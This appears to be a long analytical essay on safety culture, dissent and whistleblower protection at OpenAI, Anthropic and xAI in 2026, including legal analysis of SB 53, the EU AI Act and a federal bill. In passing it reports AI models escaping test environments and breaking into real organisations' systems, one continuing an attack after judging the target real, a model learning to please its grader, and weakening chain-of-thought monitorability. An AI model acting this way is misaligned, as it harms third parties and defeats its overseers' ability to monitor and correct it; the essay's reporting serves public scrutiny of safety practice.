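The two sides seem to agree on some of the facts. Wang accepts that she opened the email, and Korbak accepts that he was in close contact with METR. They disagree about whether OpenAI's rules allowed these actions. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was developing them "in real time" during an unprecedented investigation. Dated copies of the policies and of Korbak's messages would probably settle much of this disagreement, and the IT department's records should show whether Wang asked for her access to be removed.

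OpenAI has a reasonable case for being strict, because its models can find unknown security flaws and careless handling of the details could help an attacker. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it may have legal reasons for not describing them. But a vague public accusation is hard to answer. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, before a security guard walked him out of the building.

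Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. Their letter gives little direct support for this, because it doesn't describe a safety decision that they opposed and lost. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, and by Balesni's account senior people supported his work with other companies. The three may have broken rules, OpenAI may have used minor violations as a pretext, or managers may have begun to punish conduct they had tolerated a month earlier. The third possibility would fit the letter's description of shifting norms and wouldn't require anyone to be lying.

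The closest thing to an underlying disagreement is about whether people can still monitor new models. Many of OpenAI's new safeguards depend on software that reads a model's chain of thought, and they get weaker if that text stops revealing what the model is doing. Korbak had been investigating why this had happened in Astra-class models. The three want labs to avoid any development that makes this monitoring less reliable for as long as safety depends on it. Pachocki largely shares their diagnosis and has publicly called this kind of monitoring "fragile" and said that the trend was negative. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI lost two people who were studying why one of its main ways of detecting problems was becoming less reliable.

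This was at least the third time since 2024, after Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ryan Beiermeister, that a critic at OpenAI had lost a job for a reason the critic disputed. The pattern looks bad, but selection bias may exaggerate it. Outsiders can't tell whether critics are at greater risk without knowing how many other people OpenAI dismissed for similar violations and how many critics it kept.

### Did the dismissals silence anyone?

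Korbak and colleagues argue that the dismissals have made people still at OpenAI afraid to speak and work in ways that were normal before. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". OpenAI replied that the dismissals weren't for speaking out. Even if that is true, staff could still be afraid, because a chilling effect depends on what they believe about OpenAI's motives.

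Fear reduces the chance that a problem gets reported by a larger proportion when fewer people have noticed it. Suppose each employee who notices a warning sign has a 30% chance of escalating it, and fear cuts that to 15%. If five people noticed, the chance that at least one speaks up falls by a third, from 83% to 56%. If only one person noticed, it falls by half, from 30% to 15%. Only a few people seem to have known about the Hugging Face warnings, so they are the kind that would be most likely to go unreported in a company where employees are afraid to speak up.

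The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. The company denied abandoning its commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In November METR was one of four organisations in OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments, so OpenAI had not ended that work by then. But a company can keep an auditor and still make its staff nervous about talking to that auditor. The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if OpenAI was right about all three dismissals.

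The researchers' evidence of fear in October was their own impression of former colleagues. OpenAI could test that impression by publishing how many reports it received under its Raising Concerns Policy in the three months before the dismissals and the three months after. A fall wouldn't be conclusive, since it might also mean that there was less to report, so an anonymous survey like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's would help. METR and the other assessors could ask staff whether they had held back a concern since October.

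### A resignation and the November rules

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic criticizing the company. He says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompany its major launches. He called OpenAI's culture "broken" and argued that its practice of releasing products, finding problems and then improving its guardrails "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. TechCrunch didn't report any connection between his resignation and the dismissals.

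The events of the previous 18 months fit this description. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o after users complained, and extended its monitors to hacking tests after a break-in. It replied to Robinson that it continues to improve its safety measures, but this doesn't really answer him, because he was criticising the method of improving after each failure. A better defence would be that nobody can foresee every fault in a new kind of system, so a lab has to learn from failures while they are small, though this defence gets weaker as the failures get larger.

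Robinson wants AI labs to operate like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Such safeguards might prevent many accidents, but the surveys at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission showed that they don't guarantee staff will speak up.

The rules OpenAI published in November partly do what Robinson wants. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the reviews between stages require OpenAI to produce more of its evidence in advance. Automatic shutdowns also mean nobody has to argue for stopping a dangerous run. These protections would probably have caught much of what happened in July.

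Automatic alarms catch only what their designers thought to look for. In May, according to OpenAI, a team of people noticed an agent using the message board. A few employees may notice the next unexpected sign in the same way, without being sure that it matters. The company could keep a log of such observations that every on-call responder can search. If the May team had written down what it saw there, a search for "message board" on June 27 would have found it.

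## Do labs with less internal conflict decide better?

OpenAI's disputes have led to leaks, lawsuits and dismissals. Anthropic has had fewer public fights over safety because its founders left OpenAI together and largely agreed about the dangers of AI. xAI has also had fewer, because it has had few safety staff and, by several accounts, has rarely listened to them. Both companies made serious mistakes in 2026. Anthropic's were mostly errors that nobody had noticed, while xAI made its mistakes after its own staff had warned it.

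### What disagreement has changed at Anthropic

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Experts draft the report, and a separate group of staff looks for weaknesses in it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision, and the board receives the reviewers' comments. Staff with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted report, so they can tell if the public version omits something important.

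The best-documented internal disagreement is about the August 2026 report, in which Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The change was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, according to a review quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because recent incidents had made it less certain. The more cautious side won, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had not broadly slowed its development.

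Outsiders know about this argument because Anthropic used its own model, Claude Mythos 5, as a critic. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft report misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. According to the model's review, the draft was largely faithful, but one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but didn't delay the report to address them. Few human critics get such wide access, but a Claude model reviewing Claude models is hardly independent, as the review acknowledged.

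An earlier review had a similarly limited effect. After Anthropic's stress-testing team and METR commented on Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), the company's edits clarified the situation but introduced no new safeguards. Internal criticism has clearly changed how Anthropic describes its risks, but cases in which it changed what the company trained or released are harder to find.

### The promise to pause

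Anthropic made its biggest policy change of the year on February 24, 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new policy dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

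This argument is reasonable but also convenient for a company that wants to keep building. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected some people to be upset and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. A commenter replied on LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him, in almost every conversation on the subject, that the policy was an explicit commitment.

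Some staff therefore seem to have understood the promise differently from the person who argued for dropping it. But no public account shows how many employees opposed the change or what they said. Those staff may have found the argument convincing, or may have objected privately and lost.

Two weeks before the revision, Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team, resigned. According to Tech Brew, he wrote in a letter that he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most". The blog post *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns* presents this as pressure to sacrifice safety for a competitive advantage. But the sentences it quotes don't mention competition or any particular decision, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic overruled a warning.

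### A resignation that colleagues endorsed

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped the stakes. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

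Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied, "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) reports that Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

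These replies suggest that Anthropic's staff can express alarming views about AI in public. But Coxon disagreed mainly about what to do. His colleagues agreed that the danger was real, and the company kept building AI. Amodei said that slowing down for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026), but Anthropic wants the industry to slow down together.

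Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he hadn't seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared it would have to cut corners later, and thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive less likely, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. Dozens of members of Congress called for action within days (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*), but no public evidence shows that his resignation changed a decision at Anthropic.

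### Groupthink

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that members of a close-knit group may want unanimity so much that they stop examining the alternatives realistically. His best-known example is the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which President Kennedy's advisers supported although some had private doubts. Janis listed warning signs, including a belief in the group's own morality, a stereotyped view of its opponents, and silence from members with doubts.

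Coxon's description of Anthropic resembles the first two of these signs. But many committed groups think well of themselves and badly of their rivals, and sometimes they are right. Janis also chose cases whose outcomes he already knew, which makes it easy to find faults in the discussions that preceded a disaster.

Later tests gave his theory mixed support. Matie Flowers published an experiment in 1977 in which some leaders encouraged discussion and others promoted their own solution early. Groups with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether members already knew each other made no measurable difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared historical decisions in 1992 and found that poor procedures predicted groupthink much better than close ties did. In 1994 a meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and colleagues found that groups held together by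 personal liking tended to make worse decisions, while commitment to the task tended to help.

These results are fairly reassuring for a lab whose staff share a mission, provided its leaders don't announce the answer first. But people who share a mission can still make the same errors, especially where hard evidence is lacking. Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that its best model couldn't easily automate the work of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model.

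The opinions of 16 colleagues aren't independent. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.3, averaging all 16 answers is only about as accurate as averaging three independent ones (16 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.3) ≈ 2.9). A lab could reduce this problem by including outsiders in the group who don't share its assumptions or own its stock.

### The errors that nobody noticed

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. Two days later Anthropic started searching its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and soon found six in which Claude models had also broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in total (Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026)). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection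 open.

One model uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, continued an attack after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The earliest incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz asks why anyone should be sure that Anthropic would notice dangerous behaviour by its models, when it missed these incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

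The Next Web describes a longer lapse, from May 2025 to April 2026, when Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons didn't run on chats by contractors who were giving feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs that might have revealed the problem. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but it retroactively raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

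A shared belief in the company's caution could make such errors more likely, because people check less when they assume careful colleagues have already checked. Suppose three people review a test environment, and each independently misses a given fault 20% of the time. All three will miss it less than 1% of the time. If each person skips half the reviews because they trust the others, the chance that nobody finds the fault rises to about 22%.

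There is no direct evidence that this happened at Anthropic, and OpenAI made similar mistakes despite its internal conflicts. But Anthropic admitted that some reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments, which then stayed in use too long (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). According to the Risk Report, the company also believed it had removed almost every fault that exposed its models' reasoning to the training process, but then found more.

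### Did Anthropic need to pause?

In August 2026, Anthropic seemed less cautious than OpenAI. On August 14, Anthropic argued that it wouldn't have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. Four days later, OpenAI announced a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*).

On August 31, however, Anthropic revealed that it had also stopped some work. The previous month, it had suspended external tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills, briefly suspended its internal ones, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Some of this work was probably still paused when Anthropic argued that no pause was needed. Its argument and its actions are compatible, because it had stopped certain training environments but not all work on its strongest models. Still, the companies' mid-August announcements made their responses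 look more different than they were.

In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called both companies' pauses a good first step but said the industry needed predictable and verifiable rules. That criticism is fair of Anthropic in particular, which had dropped its firmest rule on pausing six months earlier. Its policy now lets it pause whenever it thinks fit, which leaves the decision to its leaders' judgement.

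### When trust brings problems out

Trust can also help people find errors. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a management researcher at Harvard, found that hospital units with better teamwork recorded more medication errors, the opposite of what she had expected. She concluded that nurses in those units were more willing to report mistakes, while nurses elsewhere hid them.

Edmondson then studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she defined psychological safety as a shared belief that members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or questioning a plan. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their mistakes, and teams that learned more performed better. Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from closeness, which can make people less willing to disagree. Her studies measured how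 safe teams felt but didn't try to change it, so good performance may also have made some teams feel safer.

Some of Anthropic's decisions fit this more favourable account of agreement. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training after noticing that a model was learning to please its grader. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. The same month, its security team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

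OpenAI's Superalignment team, by contrast, struggled to get the computing power its leaders had publicly promised. Anthropic may have moved people quickly because most of them already agreed that the problem was serious. Anthropic also describes its approach to the July incidents as "blameless", which should make staff less afraid to report mistakes. These are the company's own accounts, though, and it hasn't published a survey showing whether employees feel able to object.

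### The quiet at xAI

At xAI, the lack of open conflict seems to have had much less to do with trust. Mowshowitz notes that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, has said the company has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety. Without a separate department, an engineer with doubts may not know whom to tell, although having one can give other staff an excuse to ignore risk.

The results became public around the end of 2025, when users of Musk's social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. In January xAI limited image generation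 on X to paying users, then announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing.

The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that X's safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. It also reported that xAI's own safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. CNN reported that Musk had complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image generator shortly before the scandal, and that three people who had worked on safety left around the same time. They didn't publicly give reasons, so their departures alone don't show that Musk had overruled them.

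Former employees were blunter when they spoke to The Verge that February. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI, and another said Musk was trying to make the model less restrained because he associated safety with censorship. These were anonymous accounts from people who had left, but they fit the other reports. Two of xAI's founders also left that month, though they weren't safety staff and didn't criticize the company publicly. A team of two or three people can hardly become a faction, so the lack of visible conflict probably reflects the critics' lack of power more than employees' agreement with Musk.

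### Why three labs can't settle it

| Lab | Open conflict over safety | A serious failure in 2026 | How the company or the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frequent | Models broke into Hugging Face | Company alerts, after staff had missed earlier signs |
| Anthropic | Rare | Models broke into three organisations' systems | A search of old records, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| xAI | Rare, with few safety staff | Grok made sexualised images of real people | Users and the press |

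The lab with the most open conflict doesn't clearly have the worst record, and the two quieter labs failed in very different ways. The labs also differ in many ways besides their level of conflict. Grok is built into a social network where anyone can post a photograph of someone else, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers. Anthropic and OpenAI have far more safety staff than xAI had in 2025. Musk's dominance of xAI could also explain both its weak safeguards and the lack of argument about them.

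Labs also differ in how much they disclose, which further distorts the comparison. If one lab has 10 serious faults and publishes nine, while another has 30 and publishes three, the safer lab will appear to have three times as many. Anthropic publishes long reports about its own mistakes and xAI publishes much less, so a count of known errors would probably be unfair to Anthropic. Outsiders also know about OpenAI's conflicts partly because a lawsuit forced its leaders to testify, and nothing similar has exposed Anthropic's private arguments.

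The labs are also not independent of each other, since several of OpenAI's critics moved to Anthropic. If Anthropic now makes better decisions, that could be because it hired careful people, whether or not they argue with each other.

Comparing teams within one company would remove many of these differences. Outside assessors could ask each team Edmondson's questions about speaking up, then use the company's records to measure how long the first sign of a problem took to reach someone with the power to stop the work. If teams that felt safer passed on warnings sooner, that would be better evidence about trust than any comparison with rival companies.

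## What protects employees who disagree, and does it work?

Employees are more likely to pass on a warning if they don't expect to lose their job or savings over it. Since 2024, AI labs have dropped some of their harshest contracts, and California and the European Union have begun to protect staff who report broken safety rules. An employee who thinks a release is a mistake even though it breaks no law has much less protection. Evidence from other industries suggests that whistleblowers often suffer even when the law protects them.

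### Shares in exchange for silence

Much of an AI researcher's pay comes as shares in the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, understood that he would lose his shares within 60 days if he didn't sign. He refused, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

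The news site Vox revealed the agreements that May. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI promised not to carry it out. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had also banned criticism, and released the people who had signed them from that ban.

In Hirschman's terms, OpenAI's agreement stopped people who had chosen exit from using voice afterwards. Outsiders can usually hear criticism most easily from former employees, because the company can no longer fire them. Nobody knows how many stayed quiet because of the agreement, since those who signed couldn't say so.

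On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risk, to let staff who protect trade secrets discuss risks in public, and to provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Their most controversial request was that companies not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

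Six of the 13 signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee who signed by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing in particular to warn about.

### Two colleagues under California law

Suppose Ruth, a safety tester, discovers that her lab released a model without running a test that its published safety framework requires. Her colleague Omar thinks the lab followed every rule but still shouldn't have released the model.

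California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A lab that skips a test it promised to run may therefore be breaking the law. Ruth can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague in a similar job who has the power to investigate.

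Omar has to meet a much higher standard. He needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful supervision, or a model escaping control. Omar may qualify if he fears that the model will help someone make a biological weapon, but almost certainly not if he thinks it flatters vulnerable people. Probably none of the four product disputes at OpenAI, Meta and Google would have met this standard. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law wouldn't help an engineer who objected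 to a project like Maven.

Sayidali and colleagues reasonably criticise the catastrophic threshold, but they describe it as the only basis on which SB 53 protects safety disclosures. SB 53 also protects reports of violations like Ruth's, which don't have to involve a catastrophe.

These protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. OpenAI's on-call responders, who traced the alarm in June 2026, would probably qualify, but an engineer who noticed the same behaviour while training a model might not.

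California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report illegal conduct to the government or to someone in charge. If an employer disciplines or dismisses them within 90 days of the report, the law presumes retaliation until the employer gives a legitimate reason, as CalCPA's *Don't Labor Under New Laws* (2024) explains. An engineer outside the safety teams would have this protection when reporting what Ruth found, but not when raising Omar's objection.

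An employee who sues under SB 53 first has to show that their report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. If a judge took that to mean at least 75% likely, a company whose explanation was 60% likely to be true would lose, although 60% would be enough in an ordinary civil case. A judge can also order the company to hold off on the dismissal while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding. These rules would be useful in disputed dismissals like Ryan Beiermeister's, although her concerns about erotic chat and child safety might not have qualified under SB 53.

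### What a vague promise does to Ruth

Ruth's protection depends heavily on how precisely her lab worded its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. If the framework says only that the lab may consider a test, skipping it isn't a violation, and Ruth is in the same position as Omar.

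The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied scored between 8% and 34% overall, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best commitments its competitors had already made would score 54%. The gap was widest for governance, where the median was 20% and the best combination would score 75%. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

SB 53 may make this worse, because it lets the attorney general fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. But the law also requires companies to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to the framework, which at least makes it easier to notice when a promise becomes vaguer.

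### Europe

In the EU, protection began on August 2, 2026. Article 87 of the AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act. The directive bans dismissal and other retaliation. If employees show that they made a report and were then treated worse, the employer has to prove that it had another reason.

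The directive protects anyone with a professional relationship to the company, if EU law governs that relationship. A guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of an employee who reports that a powerful model has inadequate cybersecurity. But many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic work in California, where the directive can't prevent their dismissal. It doesn't cover Google DeepMind's headquarters in London either. British law, however, has long protected workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, and this would cover some of Omar's worries.

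People with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models can send reports through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The AI Office, which enforces the rules on such models, should confirm receipt within seven working days and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. This is slow, because a lab may release another model before the feedback arrives.

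The AI Office has more power to act on a report than California does. Since August it has been able to demand documents, get access to models and require corrections, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Omar would still need to point to a rule. The directive covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules even if it technically complies with them, and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. He could argue that the release defeated the purpose of that duty, but he would risk a court interpreting the duty differently.

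### The bill in Congress

The proposal that would help Omar most, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is still only a bill. Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons and four colleagues introduced it in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. They were responding partly to severance and confidentiality agreements that discouraged people from going to the government, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025).

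The bill covers current and former employees and contractors in any job. They could report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill doesn't set a minimum number of deaths that the danger must threaten. Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that employees also wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken the law. Omar could therefore report the release if he could describe a particular danger that the lab was ignoring. A general belief that AI companies are moving too fast probably wouldn't be specific enough.

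The bill might help Ruth less than California's law does. It protects only reports of federal violations or serious dangers, and a lab that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, a state law. Ruth might therefore have to show that skipping the test had left a real danger.

Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hadn't decided within 180 days, the employee could go to federal court and demand a jury. The remedies would include getting the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration. The bill doesn't mention shares, so a court would have to decide whether lost shares count as damages.

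| Law | Whom it protects | Where they can report | Does it cover Ruth? | Does it cover Omar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Attorney general, federal authorities, some managers and colleagues | Yes | Only if he reasonably fears a catastrophe |
| California's general law | All employees | Government, people in charge at the company | Yes | No |
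| EU directive | People whose work falls under EU law | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public | Yes, if the missed test breaches the AI Act | Probably not |
| Federal bill (not in force) | Current and former employees and contractors | Managers, regulators, Congress | Perhaps | Yes, if he can identify a specific danger |

The bill has made little progress, although *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 organisations endorsed it. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it in committee in July 2026. In June, Grassley and Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Congress doesn't seem to have enacted either version by early December.

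Federal legislation could even reduce existing protection. A Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on the wording, those laws might include SB 53. Two days later, ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, and its allies asked the Senate to keep strong state laws, but they listed whistleblower protection as a further measure that deserved attention, not as a minimum demand.

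### What the labs promise

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, prohibits retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline. The company's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, lists "employee escalation" as one way of discovering a safety incident but doesn't mention anonymity or retaliation. The board's safety committee oversees changes to the framework, which is different from hearing an employee's objection to a release.

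Anthropic's 2025 policies put more of these protections in the safety framework itself. Staff could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer about possible violations. The company promised to protect them from retaliation and to give them a route to the board if the complaint was about that officer. It also promised that no agreement would stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Google's general code of conduct prohibits retaliation too, but Google DeepMind's 2025 framework doesn't seem to include a procedure for staff who object.

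These promises mostly help Ruth. An officer who investigates violations can confirm her report that the lab skipped a test, but has nothing to investigate when Omar reports that the rules are too weak. Omar needs something closer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's panels for differing opinions.

SB 53 now requires every large developer to let covered employees report dangers and violations anonymously, and to update them every month on the investigation. The company must also show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for anyone accused in a report. Previously, a chief executive could decide whether the board heard about a complaint. But a report that arrives just after a quarterly summary could still take three months to reach the directors, and customers may be using the model by then.

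Anonymity is also harder to provide than it sounds. If only four people saw a test result, a report that mentions it narrows the author down to those four, and their manager probably knows which of them was upset about it. Reports of problems that few people know about most need protection, but they are also the easiest to trace.

### Do protected whistleblowers keep their jobs?

The best-known evidence on how corporate whistleblowers fare is discouraging. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them to resign or significantly changed their job.

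That figure covers only people whose allegations and names became public, and omits those whose managers quietly fixed the problem. It also relies on the whistleblowers' own accounts of fewer than 40 cases. But an employee deciding whether to report a serious problem has to consider that it may end this way.

Legal protection didn't help much at first. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned retaliation against people who report fraud at listed companies. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the first three years of decisions and found that employees won only 3.6% of cases at the initial stage and 6.5% on appeal. Some of the complaints were surely weak, and companies settled others. But officials also rejected many because the law's definitions didn't cover the employee or the subject of the report. SB 53 also defines both narrowly, so it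 may have the same problem. The federal bill uses the same complaint procedure as Sarbanes-Oxley, but its broader definitions might prevent some of these failures.

Money seems to make a larger difference. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep a share of what it recovers, which makes reporting especially worthwhile in health care. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere, though health care may differ in other ways. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers rewards. A share of the fines might persuade Ruth to come forward, but it wouldn't help Omar, because there would be no fine in his case.

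There seem to be no comparable figures for AI labs, and no published survey of whether staff at several labs would report a concern. California's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of reports from covered employees each year from January 2027. Without such a survey, a low number of reports will be hard to interpret.

### Should a worried employee ever leak?

Labs have good reasons to keep some information secret. A document that explains how a model broke out of its test environment could help someone else's model do the same. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who lost his job at OpenAI over an alleged leak, had warned the board that the company wasn't protecting its secrets well enough from foreign spies.

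When the Right to Warn letter came out, Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that safety staff who revealed confidential information would end up knowing less about the problems they are supposed to catch. He wrote that labs had let these staff voice their worries in public for years, on condition that they kept confidential information private. If they broke that condition, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings.

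Even a small risk of leaks gives leaders a strong reason to restrict information. If each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, and 200 people know it, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 63%. To keep that chance below 10%, the company can tell at most 21 people, who may not include the person who would have recognised the danger. The hidden-profile experiments showed that a group does best when every member has all the facts, so leaks can damage safety decisions even if they reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

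A common explanation for leaks is that nobody inside the company will listen. The Ethics Resource Center, an American non-profit, found in a 2011 survey that fewer than one in five employees who reported misconduct took it outside their company, and that most of those had reported it internally first. This suggests that most people start by trying to solve the problem where they work, though it doesn't prove that the company's response led them to go outside. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI's human resources department gave him a formal warning for sending his security memo to the board. Colleagues who believe him have less reason to take their own concerns to the board.

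A good internal route won't prevent every leak. Omar may get a fair hearing, lose the argument and still think the release is dangerous. The Right to Warn letter would protect him if he published confidential information after other processes had "failed", but it doesn't explain whether losing the argument counts as a failure. If it does, any employee who is sure enough can overrule the company. Otherwise, a lab could hear every objection and ignore them all.

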